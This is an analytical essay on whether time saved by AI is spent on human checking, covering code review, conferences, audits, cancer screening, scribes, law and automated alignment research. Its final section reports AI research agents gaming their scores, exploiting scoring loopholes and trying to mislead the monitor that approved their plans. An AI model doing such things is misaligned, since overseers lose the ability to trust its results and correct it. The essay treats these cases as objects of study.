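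These companies have mostly let work wait longer for review, and some have also checked it less. AI reviewers now do some of the reviewing. According to GitHub figures cited by Osmani, an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub.

### Moving checks away from the reviewer

Some teams try to catch problems before a person reviews the work. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) draws on interviews with five software practitioners and a survey of 50. One interviewee, a software architect, estimated that reviewing an AI-made implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. He now spends about two-thirds of his time refining the specification the AI works from.

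Stolze and Strässle describe three layers of checking. Teams write down their design rules for the AI in advance. Automatic tests then reject code that breaks those rules, and people focus on whether the design makes sense and whether someone could diagnose a failure. How much of the code people read depends on the stakes. The architect would accept a short-lived prototype that no developer understands line by line, but for a database migration he wants someone to understand every statement.

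This is shallower human review, in which machines check some of what people used to check. Machine checks work for rules that a team can state precisely. But another interviewee described code as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why", and automatic tests pass code like that. A reviewer who approves it has little ability to correct it later, so she is providing less oversight, as defined here, than the passing tests suggest.

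The evidence is thin. Five interviews can show how some teams adapt, but not how common or successful this is. In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Garousi (2026) draws on eight sources, seven of them blogs and similar pieces by practitioners, and took no measurements. Among other remedies, he proposes setting a fixed amount of time for reviewing AI output. This would protect engineers from endless reviewing, but each item would get less human attention as output grows, unless the team also finds a faster way to check it.

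Spotify has put more weight on catching problems after the merge. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company's monthly merged changes more than doubled, and the company changed how it tests code, monitors live systems and reverses bad changes. Undoing a change quickly makes a missed error less harmful, which lowers K in the queueing model and justifies a lighter check. A lighter check is reasonable for a fault in a playlist, but quick reversal doesn't help with a leak of private data, which nobody can undo.

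### Conferences with a fixed deadline

Any author can submit work to a scientific conference, and a small group of volunteers has to judge it. AI has made it much easier to write a paper that makes progress on an important open problem without understanding the field. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. But STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions to the 2027 editions of two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66%, and that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, went from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

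STOC can't let papers wait, because it has promised decisions by 1 February 2027 on papers due by 2 November 2026. The organisers therefore tried to reduce the number of submissions. No author may appear on more than five. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, to discourage people from sending in unfinished drafts. Each paper also needs a 20–30 minute video in which an author explains the work, and the organisers treat a paper without one as withdrawn.

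STOC nonetheless received about twice as many papers as before. The public list shows 1,665 submissions, slightly above the 1,200–1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect, though some may since have dropped out for lack of a video. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would read about 24 papers with 800 submissions and about 50 with 1,665.

A limit of five papers per author doesn't stop a thousand new authors from submitting one each. It may still have reduced the total, but we can't tell by how much without a similar conference that had no limit. ICLR was stricter with new authors, allowing only one paper from anyone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field, and 20 from everyone else. That targets newcomers who use AI to enter a field they don't know, but it also prevents a talented student with two good papers from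 submitting both.

STOC's videos also allow shallower review. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. This saves the hours it takes to check a long proof, but it tests whether the author understands the result, not whether the result is true. Reviewers could reject a correct proof because its author presented it badly, and a good talk doesn't rule out an error in the proof.

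The committee has also added some reviewing capacity by letting reviewers use AI with the authors' consent. Making papers public removes the worry about confidentiality. All of these rules are experiments, and nobody can judge them until the decisions are out. FOCS, the other leading conference in the field, has not yet decided how to change its review process. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) are asking researchers for their views in *FOCS community survey*, which is open until 4 January 2027.

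### Open-source projects and security flaws

Open-source software projects take proposed changes from strangers and have no deadline for deciding on them. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay by a programmer, describes two ways of coping. At OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, more than 2,500 pull requests had been left to build up. Pi, a tool for writing code with AI, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust, and sometimes stops taking contributions for a while.

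OpenClaw's approach amounts to longer waits. Meanwhile, the rest of the code changes, so an old pull request eventually no longer fits, and its author may have lost interest. Many contributions in a long queue are in effect rejected unread. Under Pi's approach, people at least know the status of their contributions, though it also turns away good work from unknown contributors.

Osmani, who maintains several open-source projects, has chosen shallower review for most changes. He asks AI agents to sort incoming pull requests by risk, spends a few minutes confirming those that look safe, and reads the dangerous ones carefully. He makes every merge decision himself. This approach is close to the best one for a busy reviewer in the queueing model, and it works as long as the agents rarely mistake a dangerous change for a safe one.

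Reports of security flaws put maintainers under more pressure, because ignoring a real one can be disastrous. Someone can produce a plausible report with AI in minutes, but a maintainer may need hours to confirm that the flaw doesn't exist. The curl project, which makes a very widely used program for transferring data, received many worthless reports written with AI. In early 2026 it ended its cash rewards for security reports to give people less reason to send worthless ones. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said later that year that reports were arriving faster than ever, though far fewer were worthless.

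Better AI tools change the problem because more of their reports are correct. While checking a change to the encryption code of TrueNAS, a storage system, Anthropic's review agents found an older bug in neighbouring code that silently emptied a temporary store of encryption keys every time the system synchronised. The code was checked more thoroughly as a result, but the maintainers also had another bug to fix. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, looks for bugs on a much larger scale by giving selected companies and maintainers access to a model that is unusually good at finding flaws.

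If a project can fix 10 flaws a month and AI finds 200 at once, the last one will stay open for 20 months. Accepting fewer reports wouldn't help, because the flaws would still be in the software and an attacker with a similar model may find them too. Glasswing restricts who can use the model, which gives maintainers some time before attackers catch up, and they can fix the most dangerous flaws first. AI can also draft the patches, but somebody has to check that each one works and breaks nothing else, so the patches join the same review queue.

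## What have auditors, doctors and lawyers done with time that machines saved?

Auditors and radiologists are paid to check things, and lawyers are paid for careful judgement, whereas programmers review code as a step towards working software. Auditing, radiology and law should therefore be a closer guide to AI oversight than travel or housework. Breast screening has also had a large randomised trial that followed people for two years to see what the checkers had missed, and the studies of code review include no trial like it.

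### One audit per company per year

Publicly traded companies need an auditor to check their accounts every year. Software now matches invoices with orders, reads leases and contracts, and flags unusual transactions. It can go through every transaction in a company's books, whereas people working by hand could test only a sample. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) cites a study in which drones and counting software cut a stock count from 681 hours to 19.

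Faster audits don't lead to many more audits, because each company needs only one a year. *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022) reports 4,866 audits by the 36 largest American firms in 2010 and 4,558 in 2019. Firms could instead use the saved time to check each company more deeply, or they could employ fewer people, charge less or keep the difference as profit.

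Fedyk and colleagues had no record of which audits used AI. They searched the CVs of more than 310,000 employees for AI skills instead, and worked out what share of each firm's staff were AI specialists. The average share was tiny (0.08% in 2010 and 0.37% in 2019), but a few specialists at head office can build tools for everyone. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's share over three years went with these changes:

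| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of a restatement | −5.0% |
| Audit fees after one year | −0.9% |
| Audit fees after three years | −2.1% |
| Accounting staff after three years | −3.6% |
| Accounting staff after four years | −7.1% |
| Junior staff after four years | −11.8% |

A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published, so a fall in restatements suggests that auditors missed fewer errors. Partners at the eight largest firms told the researchers that AI took over routine tasks and let people concentrate on the riskier parts of the accounts. Fees fell by less than staff numbers did, which suggests the firms also kept some of the saving.

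Law and Shen dispute the result on jobs. They compared audit offices that hired a first AI specialist with offices that had none, and found that the number of auditors rose by 4.3% after the hire, mostly in junior and middle ranks. When they repeated the earlier analysis, the fall in staffing held up well only if they controlled for both firm size and "Big Four" membership. They also point out that Fedyk and colleagues measured growth in staff numbers, which can slow without a firm cutting anyone. The earlier study's figures support this point, since they imply that the 36 firms' accounting staff rose from about 54,000 to 99,000 over the decade, though part of the increase may come from more people putting their CVs online.

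Law and Shen's comparison has problems too. An office may hire an AI specialist because it is already winning clients. Law and Shen tried to account for this using differences in the local supply of AI talent, but firms build most of their tools centrally, so an office without a specialist may also be using AI. It is still unclear whether AI has reduced the number of auditors, and neither study measured the hours spent on each audit.

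Both studies found that quality improved. In Law and Shen's data, offices with AI specialists judged more accurately whether a client could stay in business and whether its internal controls worked. These are better measures of quality than restatements, which happen only if somebody finds the mistake. Either a rise or a fall in restatements can also be taken as a sign of better auditing. *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, a study of American companies that use AI themselves, found more restatements at some of them and interpreted this as a sign that auditors were catching more errors.

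Both staffing studies end in 2019, before generative AI, and firms now face more pressure to pass the savings on to clients. KPMG's international body told its auditor, Grant Thornton, that AI should make the audit cheaper, and threatened to find another firm. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that the fee fell from $416,000 to $357,000, or 14%. KPMG had also argued that its books were simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well, so AI may explain only part of the cut. Most clients have not won similar cuts, and average audit fees rose in all but one of the European countries in a survey published in November 2025.

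KPMG has also been cutting roughly 10% of its American audit partners while introducing AI agents, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Taking Over Audit Functions. Accounting Needs to Get Ready* (2026). Fedyk and colleagues found no significant job losses above the junior level, which may no longer be true, although KPMG may have other reasons for cutting partners.

Audits may be just as good when clients pay less or firms employ fewer people, but the firms often can't tell. In 2024 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, asked the six largest firms how they approve and monitor automated tools. All six had a process for testing tools before auditors used them, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality, according to the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025). When firms monitored a tool at all, they mainly counted how many teams used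 it, typically for licensing.

The FRC encouraged the firms to develop better measures, and they may have done so since. According to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, the FRC's later guidance on generative AI leaves firms as accountable for the quality of their audits as before. But a firm that doesn't measure quality could cut the hours on an audit too far and not find out until a client collapses.

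### Half as many readings, and more cancers found

In most European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists separately examine every woman's mammograms. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace much of the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations with higher scores, but the radiologists had instructions to read the images before looking at the marks. Radiologists decided in every case whether to call the woman back for more tests.

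The first four rows below cover the whole trial and come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the underlying numbers for the row on cancers found between screenings.

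| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. The researchers counted readings rather than minutes, so the time saved could be less than 44%. But each reading would have had to take about 80% longer with AI to cancel the saving.

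Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, help to check radiologists' work because they include tumours that radiologists missed, as well as tumours that grew quickly after a clear result. The trial aimed to show that AI didn't raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. With AI, the rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. That rules out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

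Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, so for the AI group it is 338 ÷ (338 + 82). It can rise even if radiologists miss as many dangerous tumours as before, because any extra cancer found at screening increases it. In this trial, AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the other extra cancers may have been tumours that a later screening would have found, and finding those early is useful. Some may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

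Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. The trial is strong evidence that screening with about half the human reading was at least as good at catching cancer, but weaker evidence that women will live longer as a result.

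Human scrutiny per mammogram therefore fell by almost half, but total scrutiny by people and machines seems to have increased. This is probably partly because the program helped decide where a second reader would be most useful. The radiologists also didn't simply follow the program. They were told to call back women in the highest-risk 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 39% of them.

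That independence could weaken with time. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who began to use AI routinely in colonoscopies, which examine the bowel. When they worked without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. In experiments on mammography, readers also became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If radiologists lose the ability to spot an AI's mistakes, a programme that relies on one radiologist per woman has less protection than the MASAI results suggest.

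### Why screening can't absorb the time, and other scans can

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to screening every 18 to 24 months. A clinic that reads its images in half the time can't invite women more often or add younger women, because the national programme sets the ages and intervals. More women might accept their invitations if results arrived sooner, but the clinic can't screen more women than the programme invites.

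Hernström and colleagues expected radiologists to spend the saved time on more complex work with patients, but the trial did not record whether they did. Breast radiologists are scarce, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes double reading as hard to sustain in several countries. In a clinic with unfilled posts, radiologists may use the saved time to keep up with the existing queue.

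The limit holds only until the screening policy changes. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, recent guidelines extend screening to women aged 70–74 and to younger women, some from age 40 and others from 45. Suppose a programme that invites women aged 50–69 extends the range to 45–74. If each year of age has the same number of women, the programme will have 50% more mammograms to read. With the MASAI method, it would still need about 16% fewer readings than before, but the extra women would have used up most of the saving in readings. The guidelines don't depend on faster reading, but a health ministry will find them easier to adopt if it can hire fewer radiologists.

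In the rest of radiology, no programme sets the number of scans. A doctor who suspects a blood clot or a torn ligament can order one, and has more reason to if the result will come back the same afternoon. Scan volumes and demand for radiologists have both grown, even as AI tools have spread. AI isn't necessarily the cause, since scanners have improved and patients are older on average. But radiologists' limited time is one of the few things holding scan numbers down, and faster reading loosens that limit.

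Suppose AI cuts the time per scan by 30% in a hospital that reads 100 scans a day. If doctors respond by ordering 43 more a day, the radiologists work the same hours. The first 100 patients get no closer attention from a radiologist. The other 43 get a scan they would not otherwise have had, which could save a life or lead to a worrying and pointless biopsy.

### A few minutes per patient

Doctors spend much of the day writing notes. An AI scribe records the conversation with a patient and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Scribes save less time than AI does in screening, and in one trial the saving depended on the product. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla, compared with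 the control group, but didn't clearly change with Microsoft's DAX Copilot. The trial was short and covered a single academic medical centre, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

Another randomised trial gave groups of clinicians a scribe at different times and compared those who had it with those still waiting. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, and the notes were no worse, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a saving of 73 seconds per patient in an emergency department, or about 24 minutes over a shift with 20 patients. That study was not randomised, so doctors may have chosen to use the scribe for patients whose notes were easier to write.

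Comparisons without a control group can make digital scribes look better than they are. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports that in one health system, the average time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among doctors who used a scribe, but also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among doctors who didn't. The scribe can therefore account for only about 12 of the 30 seconds saved per note.

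The clearest evidence on whether doctors saw more patients comes from a pilot that compared AI scribe users with similar clinicians in mid-2024. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* reports that users spent 2.4 minutes less per appointment in the electronic records system, including 1.8 minutes less on notes. The groups didn't differ in appointments per month, appointment length, or time spent on notes after hours.

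Saving 2.4 minutes per appointment gives a doctor with 18 appointments a day an extra 43 minutes. The doctors didn't use this time to see more patients, and they apparently didn't do less paperwork in the evening either. They may have answered messages, taken a proper lunch break or looked at the patient instead of the keyboard. Looking at the patient would mean paying closer attention to them, but the study didn't measure that.

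Patient numbers may have stayed the same because of how clinics book appointments. Scattered savings of two minutes don't create a free 20-minute slot, and receptionists fill the day's slots weeks ahead. A manager could change this by shortening every slot to 18 minutes, which would raise an eight-hour day from 24 patients to 26. Microsoft has promoted its scribe, DAX, partly as a way to see more patients. It reported that clinicians at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago could do so after adopting DAX, according to Healthcare IT News' *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds*. A study that lasts a few months will miss the effects of any later changes managers make to the timetable.

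Doctors do seem to feel better. The trial with the 22-minute saving found less exhaustion among clinicians. A larger study compared more than 1,800 AI scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians and found only modest time savings. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*, its senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, doubted that these savings could fully explain earlier reports of lower burnout. Doctors may benefit more from having less to remember during a conversation than from the minutes saved.

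### Lawyers and the demand for more law

Many people assume that AI will leave lawyers with less to do. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, an essay for the New York University Law Review's online edition, argues the reverse. He gives four reasons:

- Lower costs bring in clients who couldn't previously afford a lawyer.
- There are a great many of them, since low-income Americans get little or no legal help with 92% of their civil legal problems.
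- Courts and clients come to expect more thorough work once technology makes it possible.
- AI creates new tasks, such as checking its output for invented cases.

He adds that governments may write more regulations once it becomes cheaper to comply with them.

If he is right, the elasticity of demand for legal work is at least 1, so lawyers' hours won't fall. His third reason is the hopeful one for oversight, because it means saved time goes into closer work on each case. All four reasons are plausible, but his evidence is mostly historical. When the Lexis database made it faster to search case law in the 1970s, he writes, lawyers did more thorough research instead of billing fewer hours. Word processors led to longer documents. Software for searching electronic documents created a new specialty and an industry worth billions, because the parties to a lawsuit could go through far more material.

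As with Jevons's Scottish ironworks, we can't tell how much of this growth the better tools caused. Lawyers would have had more to read anyway, because companies were producing vastly more emails and files in the years when document-search software spread, and the federal courts changed their rules on electronic evidence in 2006. A longer contract also isn't necessarily a more careful one. Courts found that computers had made their old page limit for appeals nearly meaningless, since lawyers could fit far more text on a page.

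Chang's best-known example is bank tellers. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in a branch from about 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, but branches became cheaper to run and banks increased the number of city branches by 43%. Those two changes alone would have reduced the number of tellers by about 7% (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). Chang cites a rise in the total number of tellers between 1999 and 2009, so other factors or the difference in years must explain the rise.

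His evidence from the AI period is about hiring. More than 93% of 2024 law graduates found work within ten months, a record, and law firms hired over 12% more people than the year before. He reasons that a threat from AI would already show up in these figures. But only 30% of American lawyers used AI in 2024, according to the survey he cites, so it was too early to tell. The essay gives forecasts of the hours AI could save, but no measurements of the hours lawyers have saved or how they used them.

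One of Chang's hypothetical cases also supports a weaker conclusion than his thesis. If AI cut the labour in a tenant's defence by 80%, he writes, a legal-aid clinic could represent five clients for the cost of one. Because the clinic's budget is fixed, its lawyers would work as many hours as before. Absorption would be 100%, and each tenant would get a fifth of the lawyer time. Four of the five would otherwise have had no lawyer, so they would be far better off. The fifth would have had a lawyer anyway, and whether the reduced time is enough for that tenant depends on how well the AI does the rest of the work.

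### What an outside limit protects

These professions differ in who decides how much work there is and how well someone has to do it:

| Work | Who sets the number of items | Who sets the standard | Where saved time can easily go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | The law | Auditing standards and regulators | Deeper checks, lower fees, fewer staff or profit |
| Breast screening | The screening programme | Reading rules and tracking of missed cancers | Other work in the clinic |
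| Other scans | Doctors who order them | Hospitals and radiologists | More scans |
| Doctors' notes | The clinic's timetable | The doctor who signs the note | Other tasks, until the timetable changes |
| Legal work | Clients, opponents and courts | Courts, clients and rival lawyers | More cases or longer documents |

Where someone outside the profession sets the number of items, faster work can't lead to many more of them. That removes the main way extra output reduces scrutiny per item, but it doesn't make anyone check more closely. Suppose a firm has 100 audits a year and each needs 1,000 hours to meet the required standard. If a tool halves the time, the firm can meet the same standard in 50,000 hours instead of 100,000. It could use the other 50,000 for deeper checks, but nothing obliges it to, and clients like KPMG will ask for lower fees. For the saved time to go into scrutiny, the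 regulator would have to raise the standard as the tools improve.

The standard also has to refer to something that people can measure. In screening, researchers could count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result. If radiologists had become careless, that number would probably have gone up. The FRC found no comparable measure inside the audit firms, so someone who sees an audit take half as long can't easily tell whether the auditors were more efficient or less thorough. Good measures can also be slow. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and its results on interval cancers came out in January 2026.

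AI developers mostly decide for themselves how many models to train, how many experiments to run and how thoroughly to check them. Unless a law requires otherwise, they are more like a law firm with many would-be clients than a Swedish screening clinic.

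## Does automating safety research leave researchers more time to check it?

Safety teams usually have more work in mind than they can do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers. They built AI agents to take over well-specified problems, and they want to spend the time this frees on "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment".

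That is a plan to widen the scope of research. It could still leave more time for checking, depending on how much the agents produce and how much of it a person has to verify.

### Nine agents and one score

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small "weak" model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger "strong" model learns from those labels. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

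PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it is trained on correct labels. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. If the strong model is right 75% of the time when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

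The agents had some advantages. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of what the agents spent. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked to the scoring server and keep whatever happened to score well. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their final test more like a practice test.

Results on new tasks are therefore more informative, and they were mixed. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding, about double the human result. Their second-best reached 0.75 in maths but made coding worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, but it improved the score by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had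 scored 0.78. The researchers suspect they applied it badly, and they tried only one idea, so the failure doesn't show that the agents' findings are useless at scale.

The agents also found ways to score well without doing the task. In maths, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it and ignore the weak model. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing a single answer, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. They had predicted none of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found another.

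### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, followed in August and used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. It covered ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Five agents at a time tried to reduce one failure in a small open model. Each agent wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

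The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The score for each failure is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which is found by multiplying the shares together and taking the root. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it closes nothing on one of them, its score is zero. An agent therefore can't get a high score by doing very well on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

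By this measure, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In Petri's simulated conversations, the selected methods reduced the bad behaviour for almost every failure, though sometimes much of it remained. On deception, the average score fell from 7.5 to about 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. The methods also improved models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are much stronger evidence than April's 0.97 because the agents could not optimise for the hidden tests.

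The fixes may have made the model less capable. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow precise instructions, but their tests were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell after the fixes for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as working without degrading capabilities, but these tests can't establish that.

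For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on at least one of the failures wrote 30 proposals covering seven of them. They had up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human proposal both improved the overall score and passed the capability tests.

The comparison also favored the agents because they made about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing how they scored. Picking the best of 150 attempts inflates the result too. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a typical random error of 3 points, the luckiest would look about 8 points better than it was.

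The headline figures for deception further exaggerate the gap between Claude and human researchers. Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% and human researchers 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals, while the 85% comes from the agents' best methods. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at around 60–70%.

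Chen and colleagues use the comparison mainly to support a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones. They also found that 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction, which supports the same division. If this is also true of harder problems, choosing what to measure is a better use of researchers' time than proposing methods.

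The researchers then ran a test closer to real practice. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best gave the model an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, and used only about 2,400 training examples.

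This is an impressive result for 60 hours of work, but it had less independent checking because the agent was trying to raise the score on Petri, which the main study had used as its final test. The two models were also close in ability (156 and 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks), so the test gives little evidence on whether a much weaker model could align a stronger one.

### How much would a person have to read?

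Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method in a "mini-paper" before training a model, because the agents "produce far more methods than a human could inspect by rerunning them". One published example is about 1,200 words long, which takes roughly five minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

Reading the mini-paper isn't enough to verify a method, because the agent writes it before there are any results. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field, explains the wider problem: polished papers by AI agents can hide failures that are visible only in the code and the records of the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) therefore recommends checking the research process as well as the finished paper. Nobody has published how long that takes for these methods. If reading the code, the training data and the important parts of the record took two hours per method, the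 load would be:

| Methods | Example | Reading the mini-papers (hours) | Full check (hours) | Full check (40-hour weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | The test on Opus 4.8 | 4 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 150 | The search on one failure | 12 | 300 | 7.5 |
| 1,601 | All ten failures | 128 | 3,202 | 80 |

Checking the methods would also cost far more than producing them. Running an agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the computers that train the models. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, fully checking 150 methods would cost $45,000.

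A team that wants to use only the best of the 150 methods doesn't need to check the others. It can spend two hours checking the winner, or a few days testing it on new material. This is the best reason to think automation could leave time to spare, since the amount of checking depends on how many results people rely on. But the winner needs closer checking than a typical method, because it may have come first through a lucky score or an undetected trick.

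In the August study, people did most of their checking before the search began. The researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered. With four to six benchmarks per failure, including the hidden one, that makes 2,000–3,000 items. At a minute each, reading them would take 33–50 hours, or only one to two minutes for each of the 1,601 methods. This may still be a sensible use of scarce time, because a good benchmark works equally well on every method.

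In a separate, week-long run, one such precaution changed the result. Twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a larger model. The highest-scoring submission got 48 points, more than twice the eventual winner's 21.6, largely by making the model refuse harmless requests too. It would have won if the researchers had not anticipated this and set a rule that disqualified it.

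Once the agents were at work, AI monitors did most of the checking. One read each method's code before it ran, to make sure the agent wasn't using benchmark data or copying the answers of a more capable model. Another compared the code with the mini-paper. Afterwards, a third searched the full records and found the 39 cheating attempts mentioned earlier. In 26 of these, the agent had retested the same model to try to get a better score. In ten, it had imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans (some cases fell into more than one group).

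Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. The known cheating therefore did little damage, but it is uncertain how many cases got past the monitor. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Claude still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning. People could test this by reading a random sample of the records the monitor cleared. If they found no cheating in 100, the true rate among cleared records would probably be below 3%.

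The gap between what agents write and what people can read would grow quickly at a larger scale. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. They would write about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time researchers could read about 100 million words, or roughly one part in 10,000. Lermen expects that share to fall about a hundredfold by 2030 as computing power grows.

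These numbers are hypothetical. Lermen writes that Anthropic already runs thousands of automated alignment researchers, but the April study used nine and mentioned thousands only as a possibility. Most of the text would also be rough work, which nobody reads even when a human colleague writes it. Still, a person has to rely on something other than her own reading for nearly all of the text, and people check less when a system keeps getting things right. Lermen expects careful checking to fade after the first few rounds of good results.

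### Did anyone spend the saved hours on checking?

There seems to be no published evidence that safety researchers have spent the time they saved on checking. Neither Anthropic study recorded how its researchers used their time. METR's survey of technical workers included 71 researchers, but the answers about checking have not yet been analysed.

The closest thing to a measurement is a remark in the April report, where Wen and colleagues say that they spend "far less time understanding and verifying" the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. That time saving makes automation worthwhile, but we can't tell from the remark whether they check each solution more carefully than they would have checked a colleague's.

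Some checking has moved from people to AI. Jan Leike, a leader of Anthropic's alignment research and a co-author of the April study, describes the change in his essay *Alignment is not solved*. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and doing most of the reading of transcripts for signs of misbehaviour. The transcripts may get more scrutiny in total, since Claude can read many more of them. But people used to spend some of their reviewing hours on this reading, and Leike doesn't say what his colleagues do with that time now.

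Researchers may well spend more of their time on one kind of checking, designing evaluations. Wen and colleagues think this is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research, replacing proposing and running ideas, and Anthropic calls for people to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. If people follow this advice, some of the saved hours will go into better tests. These are a forecast and a recommendation, though, and the researchers' stated reason for automating was to make room for new projects.

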